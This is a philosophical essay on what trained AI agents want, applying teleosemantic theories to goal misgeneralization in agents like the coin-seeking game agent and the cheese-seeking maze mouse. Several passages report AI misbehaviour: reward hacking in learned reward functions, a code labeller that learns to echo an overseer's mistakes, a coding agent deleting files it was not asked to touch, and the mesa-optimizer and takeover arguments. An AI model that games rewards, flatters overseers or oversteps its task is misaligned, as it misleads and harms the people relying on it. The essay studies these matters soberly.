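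The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two problems. In one, two properties always occur together, as roundness and redness do in the toy. In the other, several effects of a trait all contribute to its selection, as in the frog's chain. Sober's distinction helps with the first problem but not the second, because there was selection for every effect in the chain. So when two goals always coincided, we need to know which problem we are dealing with.

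### Links in one chain

The coin agent went right, reached the end of the level and touched the coin. This produced the reward, which strengthened the weights that had produced the run. Each step helped bring about the next, and nothing in the training history marks one of them as the goal.

Reaching the end mattered only when the coin was there, but that does not show that the goal was the coin. The same reasoning would rule out the coin, because touching it mattered only because it produced the reward, and the reward mattered only because it changed the weights. Every trained agent would then have the same goal, which is to have training strengthen its current tendencies. Saying this, like saying that whatever an animal wants, it really wants to reproduce, would not help predict what any of them will do.

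Applied to goals, Neander's principle for choosing the more distant of two causes favors the coin over the end of the level, but it then also favors the reward over the coin. Papineau's appeal to a desire's most immediate effect instead favors going right. Whether this appeal yields a single content is controversial, and Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, calls the standard teleological approach to desire "deeply problematic".

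A better place to stop is at what the network can register, much as Millikan requires the hoverfly's eyes to be sensitive to what they represent. The coin agent never observed its reward, so it is hard to see how any of its states could have been for reward as such. On this view, the content of its goal extends no further than the coin, or not even that far if the network barely registered coins. This limit depends on the agent's inputs, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that observes its rewards.

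The drift sometimes has practical consequences. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect while a human engineer checks its labels. The correct label leads to the engineer's approval, which leads to the reward. If the engineer is always right during training, the system may learn to give either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. The two differ when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, any fully capable agent will give the engineer's answer instead of its own best guess.

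When a training case separates two links in the chain, training always favours the link closer to the update. It favours the coin when the coin is away from the end of the level, and the reward when the coin is separated from the reward. So engineers can use reward to teach an agent to prefer coins to the end of the level, but not to prefer coins to reward.

### Two properties of one object

The mouse that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line faced a different kind of coincidence. Being yellow and being a line were two properties of one object, like the redness and roundness of the marbles, and neither property led to the other.

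Unlike in the toy example, the reward didn't depend on either property. The mouse earned it by reaching the object, and repainting the object would presumably not have changed the reward. So neither property seems to have caused the reward, and we have to ask instead which one guided the mouse on its successful runs. If a mouse found the line by its brightness in the green part of the picture, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest, then training strengthened its response to that brightness.

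The history of a particular network can pick out one content here, but the history of the reward cannot. Two mice trained on the same reward but with different random seeds could have acquired different goals, which would fit the finding that some agents preferred red lines and others preferred green ones.

Sometimes both color and shape will have guided the mouse. Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog's cells represent "small, dark, moving frog food", which combines everything causally responsible for the cells' selection. The corresponding goal for the mouse would be a yellow line. If so, the test levels, which contained a yellow gem and a red line, had nothing the mouse wanted, and its choice of the gem shows only that it found the gem a closer substitute for a yellow line.

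Bergman points out in a note that the more specific of two contents sometimes causes or merely goes with the more general one, and sometimes guarantees it. The coin and the end of the level merely went together, so a level can contain either without the other. But reaching a yellow line guarantees reaching something yellow. A test can therefore show that a mouse will settle for yellow things that aren't lines, but no test can give it a yellow line without giving it something yellow.

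### A means wanted beyond its use

Keys were a means to an end, because the agent collected them to open chests. They are a special case because the agent kept collecting them when they had no further use, a situation that had never come up in training.

It helps to explain this that the actor's updates depend partly on changes in the critic's estimate of future reward. Suppose the estimate is 20 before the agent picks up a key and 25 afterwards. Picking up the key earns no reward, but the rise of 5 reinforces the action much as a reward of 5 would. Training thus strengthened key-collecting directly, and nothing in the update marked the keys as only a means to something else.

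If the network acquired one state that made it seek keys and another that made it open chests, training history can give each state its own determinate content. The key-seeking state's function was to get keys, which served the further purpose of opening chests. When that state led the agent to a surplus key, it performed its function without serving the further purpose. Alternatively, the agent may have wanted only to open chests and falsely believed that every key would help. The agent's attempts to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen are some evidence against this alternative, since they suggest that keys attracted it in their own right.

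### Accepting several contents

For links in a chain, perhaps we should stop looking for a single answer. Bergman takes this view of simple states like the firing of the frog's cells. Philosophers disagree about what the firing represents even when they agree on all the facts about frogs, and they have no neutral way to decide what a correct theory should say. He thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that the state has several contents, each corresponding to a real norm that selection has created, and that the only remaining dispute is over which one to call "the content".

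Disagreement among philosophers is usually weak evidence that a question has no answer. It is stronger evidence here because observing frogs further seems unlikely to settle the question.

Bergman distinguishes this problem from a more destructive one that Saul Kripke raised. Any number of rules fit someone's past use of a word but diverge after that, just as any number of curves pass through the same points. If only past use determined meaning, words could mean anything. The equal-updates argument has the same form as Kripke's, since it allows the reward for falling into lava as a possible content. But Millikan requires a content to help explain past success, which leaves only a short list of candidates. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls such a list a representation's "indeterminacy profile". The coin agent's profile would contain going right, reaching the end,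 touching the coin and perhaps getting the reward.

He first defended such indeterminacy by comparing it to vagueness. The word "bald" has no sharp boundary, but is still useful and clearly doesn't apply to an electron. In the later paper he concludes that the two are most likely different phenomena. This removes one reason to think the indeterminacy is harmless, though the argument from disagreement doesn't depend on the comparison.

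Bergman argues that human thoughts need not be indeterminate too, because a representation's content narrows as it takes part in more inferences. A frog might learn to ignore dark moving things that follow the pop of an air gun. If its cells represented small dark moving things, learning would have made it worse at detecting them. It seems more natural to say that the cells represented food all along and that the frog has become better at recognising it. This excludes low contents, such as small dark moving things. Very high contents become implausible when a state can lead to many different actions, because the state's content can't be whatever makes one particular action succeed. A belief serves all its uses when it is true, so we should choose that condition. The argument is somewhat impressionistic, as Bergman says, but it fits the difference between frogs and people.

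However, he discusses only descriptive content. He sets desires aside for simplicity and says in his conclusion that he hasn't considered directive representations, so we can't assume that the same argument works for goals.

Varied use of a goal state may partly settle its content. Suppose an agent used one goal state to go left when the coin was on the left, to climb when the coin was on a ledge and to wait when the coin was moving towards it. No single movement would be common to these cases, so we could rule out "go right" as the goal. But if every coin produced a reward, getting the reward would be common to all of them, and varied use wouldn't rule it out. The actual coin agent is a harder case still, because it nearly always moved right, whatever was driving it.

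### How far indeterminacy spreads

Millikan agrees that selection sometimes leaves functions unclear, but she argues that the problem is local. Daniel Dennett, her opponent, holds that purposes can always be interpreted in more than one way. His view rests on a theory of meaning in which each concept depends on those around it, so a change in how we interpret one can always be balanced by changes elsewhere. The earlier swap of tea and coffee throughout Ann's mind was an example. Millikan replies that natural selection contains nothing like beliefs or inferences, so it has no network of meanings through which the uncertainty could spread.

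The peacock's tail illustrates what she means by a local problem. Its size and shape are a compromise between helping the bird fly and attracting a mate. We might not be able to say which of these the tail's present form is for, but we can still say what the peacock's eyes or feet are for. Selection can also change direction over time, as when a species lives through alternating cold and warm periods. It changes in a similar way for an agent that trains first on one rewarded object and then on another.

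If she is right, our uncertainty about the coin doesn't affect everything in the network. A state that makes the agent jump over an enemy is for getting past the enemy, whether the agent is on its way to the coin or to the end. This is an advantage over interpreting all the agent's states together, because it lets us settle what some of them are for. But all the agent's activities served the same final outcome, and we still can't identify that outcome, which is what we wanted to know.

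Millikan also describes how a clear representation can become equivocal. A stereoscope shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer seems to see one object. The question of which picture she is seeing has no good answer, because the device has removed a condition that human vision evolved to rely on. Moving the coin away from the end of the level may have had a similar effect. While the two were together, one state could guide the agent to both.

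### What behaviour reveals about a goal

An observer who knows nothing of an agent's history may still try to infer its goal from what it does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how much can be inferred this way. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data.

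*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this by grouping together reward functions that an observer of a given kind of behaviour couldn't tell apart. For example, if an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones but not always, an observer can't distinguish two reward functions that would lead it to choose with the same probabilities. This is harmless if she only wants to find the best policy and both reward functions have the same best policies, but harmful if she uses the inferred reward in a new situation where the best policies differ.

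Means and ends are especially easy to confuse. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

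When people choose between clips of behaviour, they care about what each clip is likely to lead to as well as the rewards within it. A common method of learning rewards from these choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if choices depend on both the rewards and what is likely to follow, and each comparison is between single steps from the same starting point, the method learns the long-term value of each state and treats it as the immediate reward, even with unlimited data.

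They use a three-state example to show that a small mistake of this kind can be serious. An agent needs 100 steps on average to get from its starting state to a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. The next step leads to a goal with a reward of 20, after which the agent returns to the start. This loop earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives the stepping stone a value of +1, then by that measure the loop earns about 0.21 per step, whereas staying on the stepping stone earns 1. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there permanently and receive a true reward of −1 at every step.

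More data doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a case in which the true reward function rewarded an agent for each tomato it watered. After learning from a large set of human preferences, the system instead rewarded the agent for entering any square with a tomato, and the agent stayed at one tomato rather than visiting them all.

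An observer of the key-collecting agent faces the same problem. On the training levels, an agent that wanted keys only for opening chests could behave exactly like one that also wanted keys for their own sake.

### Unknown goals and missing facts

All these results concern what an observer can find out. Millikan warns against concluding that a history is indeterminate because the evidence for it is. If somebody lost the file containing the coin agent's reward function, she couldn't recover the function from the weights, because another function would have produced the same ones, but there would still be a fact about which function the file had contained.

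The trained agent's behaviour is also determinate on a level that nobody has tried. The agent's weights set how likely it is to turn back for a coin on a ledge, and researchers can find out by running it. The equal-updates proof shows only that the difference between the two reward functions can't explain that behaviour.

The question of content is different because it could remain open even if we knew everything about the code, the training runs and the weights. Either one of the rules for choosing a link in the chain is correct and philosophers haven't yet established which, or there is no further fact and the state has several contents. The second option seems more plausible for an agent this simple, because we can describe which events caused the reward and which features guided the run, and it isn't clear what else a single correct content would explain.

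### One distinguishing case

A single training level with the coin somewhere else would be enough to distinguish the two reward functions. Suppose a toy agent can only go left or right and can't see the coin. It goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at the starting value θ = 0, and it learns with a step size of 0.1. In the first episode, the coin is on the right and the agent goes right. Both reward functions give 10, so θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of going right rises to 0.62.

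In the second episode, the coin is on the left, and the two reward functions have different effects.

| What the agent does | Chance of going right afterwards, if the coin earns the reward | Chance of going right afterwards, if the right-hand end earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Goes right | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Goes left | 0.47 | 0.62 |

From here on, the two runs have different weights. However, if the reward is for the coin and the agent runs right without reaching it, the simple formula changes nothing, because it multiplies the update by a return of zero. The agent has to reach the coin at least once before the formula can make that behaviour more likely. An algorithm with a critic can also learn from the failure, because the return was lower than the critic predicted. If the agent dies before reaching either the coin or the end, both functions give zero reward, so the level doesn't distinguish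 between them.

With the distinguishing level, training can also select for seeking coins over running right for the first time. Before that level, the two earned exactly the same reward, but now seeking coins earns more. The reward program hasn't changed, since it would always have rewarded reaching a coin in a new place.

But breaking the tie may have very little effect in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that training can still settle on the proxy when levels that distinguish the two goals are rare. An agent could therefore have a history that favours the coin, even if only narrowly, and still run past it.

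A single case also excludes only some of the rival goals. A level with the coin on a ledge is evidence against the goal of reaching the right-hand end, but not against the goal of touching any round object or, if the agent can observe its reward, the goal of doing whatever produces reward. Engineers could exclude the round-object goal by adding round objects that give no reward. They couldn't exclude the reward goal in the same way, because any level that separated the coin from the reward would train the agent to follow the reward.

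## Has the agent failed at its goal or succeeded at another?

When the coin agent runs past a coin on a ledge and carries on to the far right, we can describe what happened in at least five ways:

- Part of the agent is broken.
- All its parts work, but conditions are not Normal in Millikan's sense.
- It wants the coin and has a false belief, perhaps about where the coin is.
- It wants to go to the far right, and it succeeds.
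- No single description is correct.

Some of these are compatible. A false belief is often what a working system produces when conditions aren't Normal. But the agent has failed if it wants the coin and succeeded if it wants the far right, and the theories disagree about which it wants.

| Theory | What it implies about the run past the coin |
|---|---|
| Millikan | Conditions were not Normal, if the running was for touching the coin; the agent succeeded, if it was for going right |
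| Papineau | A false belief, if producing the reward settles what the agent wanted; success, if the most immediate effect does |
| Neander | Nothing about goals, though the agent's detector may have been accurate |
| Dretske | The agent wanted nothing, because its weights were frozen |
| Butlin | The agent did badly by the standard of earning reward, whatever it believed |
| Turner | Success, if going right is what training reinforced |
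| Shah and colleagues | The agent's behaviour fits the goal of reaching the far right |
| Bergman | No single description, if his view of simple states extends to goals |

None of these theories implies that the agent is broken.

### Why the agent is not broken

The agent's weights are the same as at the end of training, which engineers can check digit by digit. If they put the coin back at the right-hand end, the agent gets it as reliably as before. These facts count against the natural thought that the agent malfunctioned.

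Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish an anti-aircraft missile that misses its target from one that can't hit it, and count only the second as dysfunctional. They judge a thing by what we can reasonably expect of its type, so a cheap dart gun that often misses is not defective if other guns of the same model do no better. By this standard, a copy of the coin agent that could no longer jump because its file was corrupted would be broken, but an intact copy that runs past coins is not, because every intact copy runs past the same ones.

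A heart with a hole in it from birth is defective, even though it hasn't changed, because it lacks an ability that earlier hearts had. The coin agent's ancestors are the earlier settings of its weights, and there is no sign that any of them reliably fetched coins from ledges. So if the agent's function was to touch coins, the function went unperformed without the agent being defective, just as a sound heart doesn't circulate blood in an animal that has bled to death.

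Floridi and colleagues go further and argue that software can't dysfunction at all. They hold that if every copy of a program fails at what its makers wanted, the fault lies in the design. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply that this assumes engineers fully control a machine's behaviour through a self-contained program. In their view, performance can vary without either a hardware failure or a design error. Trained networks seem to strengthen their reply, since nobody chose the coin agent's weights and any design error would lie in the set of training levels.

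An agent can make a mistake even when nothing in it is broken. In *Biological mistake theory and the question of function*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that the mistakes of living things are just a kind of malfunction. That seems right, since someone with perfect eyesight can still get on the wrong bus.

### What "competently pursuing" a goal assumes

Researchers usually describe the coin agent as competently pursuing the wrong goal, which makes it sound as if they have ruled out a false belief. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. An agent that wanted the coin but was wrong about where coins are would arguably have misunderstood its environment, so it would have failed in capability. Yet their introduction suggests that the agent might not recognise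 the coin.

Suppose a courier drives quickly and safely to an address that the customer left last month. She is competent, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that her goal was to reach the old address. Shah and colleagues would attribute that goal to her, because they require only that an agent score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. This is consistent, since their definition doesn't require an inner goal. But on that definition, "she pursues the old address" only describes where she drives, so we can't infer from it whether she would turn round if someone phoned to say the customer had moved.

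The same ambiguity comes up outside the laboratory. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) considers a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The study's classifier labels uncertain cases as ordinary error, which is sensible for counting incidents but doesn't settle what happened in any one of them. The study also points out that error becomes a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models get better at complex tasks. The coin agent's skill is weaker evidence against error, because training gave it good reason to notice enemies and gaps but none to look for a coin that was always in the same place.

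### Tests that could separate a false belief from a different goal

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that claims about a model's beliefs and goals are difficult at best and possibly underdetermined. In one of their examples, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more plausible. They suggest testing models similarly, by changing what a model believes and measuring how its actions change.

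For the coin agent, the two main descriptions lead to different predictions.

| Test | It wants the coin and has a false belief | It wants to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Put the coin in plain view | It turns towards the coin, if it can recognise it | It runs on |
| Give it more information about where the coin is | It changes course, if it can use the information | It runs on |
| Edit its inner representation of where the coin is | It heads for the place the edit indicates | It runs on |
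| Train it to predict where coins are, without rewarding it for reaching them | It may start fetching them | It probably runs on |

The agent often runs past coins it could see. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how sensitive the critic's estimate was to each part of the picture, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. But this result concerns the critic, not the part that chooses the moves. An agent that runs past a visible coin may also be indifferent to it or fail to recognise it. To tell which, we would have to find out whether the network registers the coin.

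Arghal and colleagues tried something like this with the language model they tested on grids. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to decode what the model took each square to contain, and checked whether each of the model's moves was a best move on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

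This is the most direct test of the false-belief description so far, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the figure. If the model believed the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid. They fitted it slightly worse, at 82.5% compared with about 87%. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred map to the single most likely position for the model and for its destination. When they allowed several candidate positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is best, the decoded map could explain 37.4% of the wrong moves.

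One test is whether more information changes the agent's behavior. If the agent that followed the anti-expert had merely believed that its partner knew the right order, its losses should have corrected that belief, unless it had never learned to use them. The test is even less useful for the coin agent, which has no memory and gets all its information from the current screen.

In 2023, Mini and colleagues made the best-known attempt to edit an agent's inner representations, using the maze-solving mouse. Their network had 3.5 million weights and was one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese in a corner region of a different size. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 runs, dropping the rest mostly because the mouse didn't have to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances, including the one from the mouse's decision point to the cheese,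 predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

They then tried to steer the mouse to squares of their choosing. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they raised one number in one of the channels that tracked the cheese, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Moving the cheese itself worked better still.

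Another of their edits gives a better idea of what the activity stood for. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector in 100 mazes made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. Adding it had no effect. If the vector had represented how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding it should arguably have made the mouse keener. It behaves more like the information that there is cheese in a certain place, since repeating that information wouldn't make the mouse want the cheese more.

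They also built a vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the reachable corner was higher up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make that less likely. They call this a "motivational" vector. But the two mazes differed in layout, so the vector could just as well have carried information about where the corner was. Better evidence of a goal would be an edit that changed which object the mouse went for without changing its record of where each object was.

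Later work has made such edits look less straightforward. When Arghal and colleagues edited their language model's activity to move the agent or its destination, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. Editing a single layer at the kind of position where they had decoded the map had no effect. So researchers may be able to read information from a part of a network that doesn't control what the network does, which is another reason for caution about the decoded maps.

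A model that soon learns to do the right thing with further training may seem to have wanted it all along. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping trees and never stops learning. Trees grow back more slowly when few are left. As the agent became good at chopping, it cut down nearly everything and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when they were scarce. This recovery doesn't show whether the agent wanted a steady supply all along and discovered how trees grow, or wanted to chop as fast as possible until training changed that.

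Ordinary training uses reward, which can change an agent's goals as easily as its beliefs, so in the table's test the agent learns to predict where coins are without being rewarded for reaching them. If it then began to fetch coins, the most natural explanation would be that it had already wanted them but had not known where they were. Learning to predict coins could also alter the network's moves by accident. Researchers could check for this by training a second copy to predict something irrelevant, such as the background colour.

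### Whether anyone can measure goals

Some critics doubt that such tests could ever find a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internals.

Among behavioural measures, Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise one that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. It counts an agent as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't tell whether the mouse is looking for cheese or wandering about. Similarly, if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is a perfect way to reach the black hole. They accept that a measure could avoid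 some of these results by first establishing what an agent is able to do, as more recent work by Tom Everitt and colleagues does.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes for cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the tests so far may not distinguish the longer description from the shorter one. For example, the coin agent's goal could be "touch the coin" or "touch a coin that is next to a wall". A single test with a coin away from the wall can count against one of these, so the descriptions are not all equally good, but no finite set of tests will rule out all but one.

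They argue against looking inside the network to find its goal, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. The networks sorted data points into classes, so it isn't clear that they had goals at all. Raw weights are also a poor place to look for goals, because the same network can be written with its weights in many different orders. A layer of ten units, for example, can be rearranged along with its connections in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network does. Mini and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the activity of a single network in mazes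 where they knew what to look for. The classification experiment does show that we shouldn't expect to find a goal in the same place in every network.

The critics also give the example of a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take it to show that an agent's environment partly determines its goal, so a search of the agent's inner states could miss the goal. Millikan would agree that inner states alone don't determine it. Rajcic and Søgaard instead recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. That would help with safety, but a simulation can include only situations that somebody thought of.

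### The objection that history is idle

Even if the theories agreed about what the coin agent's states were selected for, their answer might be useless. Two agents with identical weights will run past the same coins, even if one was rewarded for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the far right. An agent's next action is what matters for safety, and that depends on its weights and its situation, so its history adds nothing if we already know those.

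Researchers who attribute goals for practical reasons seem to support this objection. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents weigh honesty against other demands, defends the practice because it improves prediction. Someone who infers a goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than someone who doesn't. They don't need the agent's training history to do this, and the study makes no claim about the agents' mental states.

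The objection is right about agents we understand completely, but we rarely understand them that well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that observing an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict its future choices, even if we know its goal. They imagine a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B to get the highest score. In training, A scores 0.4 on average and B scores 0.6. The system then meets patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. On one model of the disease, A would score 0.2 for these patients and B 0.8, while on another, A would score 0.8 and B 0.4. Both models fit the training data exactly, so we can't tell which one the system has learned.

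The proof assumes that the system always chooses what it expects to score best and is right about the effects of its choices in training. On these assumptions, we can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new circumstance was common in training. If the circumstance never occurred in training, as coins on ledges never did for the coin agent, the proof doesn't rule out any choice. So someone who only wants to predict the agent's next move still needs evidence beyond its past behaviour. Training history can show which features occurred together, and so which new situations are worth testing, but this is different from using it to determine the content of the agent's states.

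### Error needs a standard

The more direct reply is that without history there would be no error. The weights determine that the agent runs to the right, but not that it should have done something else. As Egan describes Neander's project, evaluating mental states as true or false requires norms, which Neander grounds at least partly in what cognitive systems are supposed to do. Bergman adds that such norms can cover more than functions. A history of selection can require a state to occur only under certain conditions, even though occurring under those conditions isn't something the state does.

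A standard can come from design as well as history. Floridi and colleagues say that an artefact's specification and design determine what counts as correct behaviour. The designers of the coin agent wanted it to get the coin, so it did the wrong thing by their standard, whatever its states represented. That standard is enough for most engineering purposes.

History can add a standard that belongs to the agent. Someone who hires a gardener to plant roses may be disappointed to find tulips. The gardener has made a mistake if he thought he was planting roses, but not if he was planting tulips for himself. With a trained agent, the designers' wishes alone can't distinguish these cases. If history can, it lets us tell whether the agent has failed at its own goal or has only not done what we wanted. So the reply succeeds as an account of what error is, but it is less successful against the worry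 about safety, because how we should correct the agent depends on how it works now.

### Keeping two notions

One way to accept both points is to use separate terms for the two things "goal" can mean. An agent's historical content would be what its states were selected to bring about, and its present disposition would be what it tends to bring about across a range of situations. The coin agent is disposed to go right, while its historical content may be the coin or may be unsettled. The yellow-seeking mouse is disposed to approach yellow things, but its historical content is cheese.

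Both notions differ from what the designers intended. Suppose the football agent that earned extra reward for touching the ball ended up chasing anything round and white. Its designers intended it to win, its states were selected for touching the ball, and it is disposed to chase round white things. We need all three facts to explain what went wrong. The designers chose the reward badly, and training then failed to teach the agent to distinguish the ball from things that look like it.

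The distinction has to apply to particular states within the network. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the error measured in training. If we applied this to the whole network, every network trained on the same measure would have the same historical content, however differently it behaved. The example of the maze-running mouse also shows that a present disposition may not be a single goal.

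Another option is to weaken the role of history without giving it up. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) responds to the Swampman problem by favouring Shea's theory of representation, which relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of older teleosemantics. This could bring the content fixed by history closer to what a system now does, but the two could still differ if the world changed after training.

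Keeping both notions seems worthwhile, as long as we don't treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. A test in which the agent runs past a coin shows something about its disposition. It doesn't show that the agent desires to go right, or that it was never supposed to get the coin. Likewise, a record showing that only coins earned reward doesn't make it any safer to rely on the agent to fetch one.

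## Human desires and natural selection

People are also products of selection, and writers on AI safety often use us as an example of how goals can go wrong. Few people try to leave as many descendants as they can. People want sex, sweet food and status, and many use contraception to have sex without having children. If natural selection is a kind of training, it seems to have trained us to leave descendants but produced creatures that want other things.

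Teleosemantics at first seems to imply that what we really want might be descendants, because it says a desire is for the outcome that explains its selection, and our desires spread because they led to descendants. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the theory has to explain why a human desire is for some earlier effect in the chain that leads to descendants, and which one.

### How the argument developed

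*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, what it was optimized to do, from its goal, what it optimizes for. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the network's objective may differ from the one used in training.

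Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from biology. To a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Plants follow inherited heuristics, but human brains search for ways to achieve their own objectives, so people do entirely new things, such as building computers. Few people care how common their genes are, so their behavior can score very badly on fitness, as when someone decides not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can occur.

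In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the analogy to argue that a superintelligent AI would pursue something alien to us and wipe us out as a side effect. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online companion, starts with squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to reproduce would need concepts like winter and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could contain such concepts. Similarly, it was easier for genes to link reward to the taste of sugar than to the idea of nutrition. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that the difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them was small until people invented foods like Oreos and Doritos.

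### From sweetness to gene copies

Eating something sweet gave our ancestors sugar, then energy, and eventually more surviving descendants. In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, Papineau argues that neither the earliest nor the latest effects in this kind of chain are what a desire is for. His example is someone whose desire for food makes her lift a spoon to her mouth. Moving her arm isn't what the desire is for, because that depends on her belief that there is food on the spoon. If she thought the food was in a cupboard, the same desire would make her go there. Digestion, health and reproduction aren't what it is for either, because they also depend on other organs.

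The table applies this to the desire for something sweet.

| Result | What it depends on besides the desire | Does sugarless candy produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the drawer | A belief that there is candy inside | Yes |
| She eats something sweet | The belief being true | Yes |
| She takes in sugar | Sweet things containing sugar | No |
| She has more energy | A working digestive system | No |
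| She leaves more gene copies | Health, fertility, a partner and luck | No |

Papineau's two criteria rule out the first row of the table and the last two, but they leave both eating something sweet and taking in sugar as possible contents of the desire. His test identifies which part of the body is at fault when a result fails to occur, but no part is at fault when someone eats sugarless candy and takes in no sugar. Kingsbury attributes this failure to the environment rather than the desire.

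A better reason to think the desire is for sweetness is that sweetness guided our ancestors' behaviour. The tongue responds to sweetness whether or not sugar causes it, so they found sugar by pursuing sweet things. People who know that a candy is sugarless also still enjoy it. A runner who wants sugar for energy before a race has a different desire, and she would reject the candy once she read the label. But this reason depends on how the desire works as well as why it spread, so the history of selection alone doesn't settle what the desire is for.

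### Papineau's super-rationalists

Selection always comes down to reproduction, which raises the question of why we have desires for sweets and sex at all. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau imagines hyper-intelligent "super-rationalists" whose only aim is to pass on their genes, and who always choose the action most likely to do so, given their information. A super-rationalist might want ice cream as a means to reproducing, but would stop wanting it on learning that it didn't help. Papineau says he isn't one, because he keeps drinking beer even though he knows it hinders his reproductive success. People also differ from insects, which have many fixed routines and can hardly adjust them in response to new information.

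In a later paper, *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau explains that the best way to reproduce is often hard to work out, and that most of our evolutionary ancestors couldn't have done so. They could work out how to get food, warmth and sex, which correlated reasonably well with reproduction. Someone who desires such things therefore doesn't have to calculate how every choice will affect her descendants. The drawback is that the desire persists even when she learns that satisfying it won't benefit them.

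Thinking also takes resources. A comment on Kaj Sotala's forum post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* points out that a dragonfly's brain is too small to understand fitness. A bigger brain would need space and energy that a dragonfly can't spare. A dragonfly that constantly calculated how to maximise its fitness could therefore be less fit than one that simply chased flies.

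Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same explanation for the squirrel's instinct as Papineau, who published the first version of his in 1993. They differ mainly in what they conclude about the resulting desires. Yudkowsky and Soares call them brittle proxies for what selection was pushing us towards, while Papineau holds that the desire for sex is simply for sex. The desire also had the functions of leading to conception and healthy offspring, but a failure to conceive may be due to a problem with the reproductive organs, and only a lack of sexual activity would show that the desire itself had failed.

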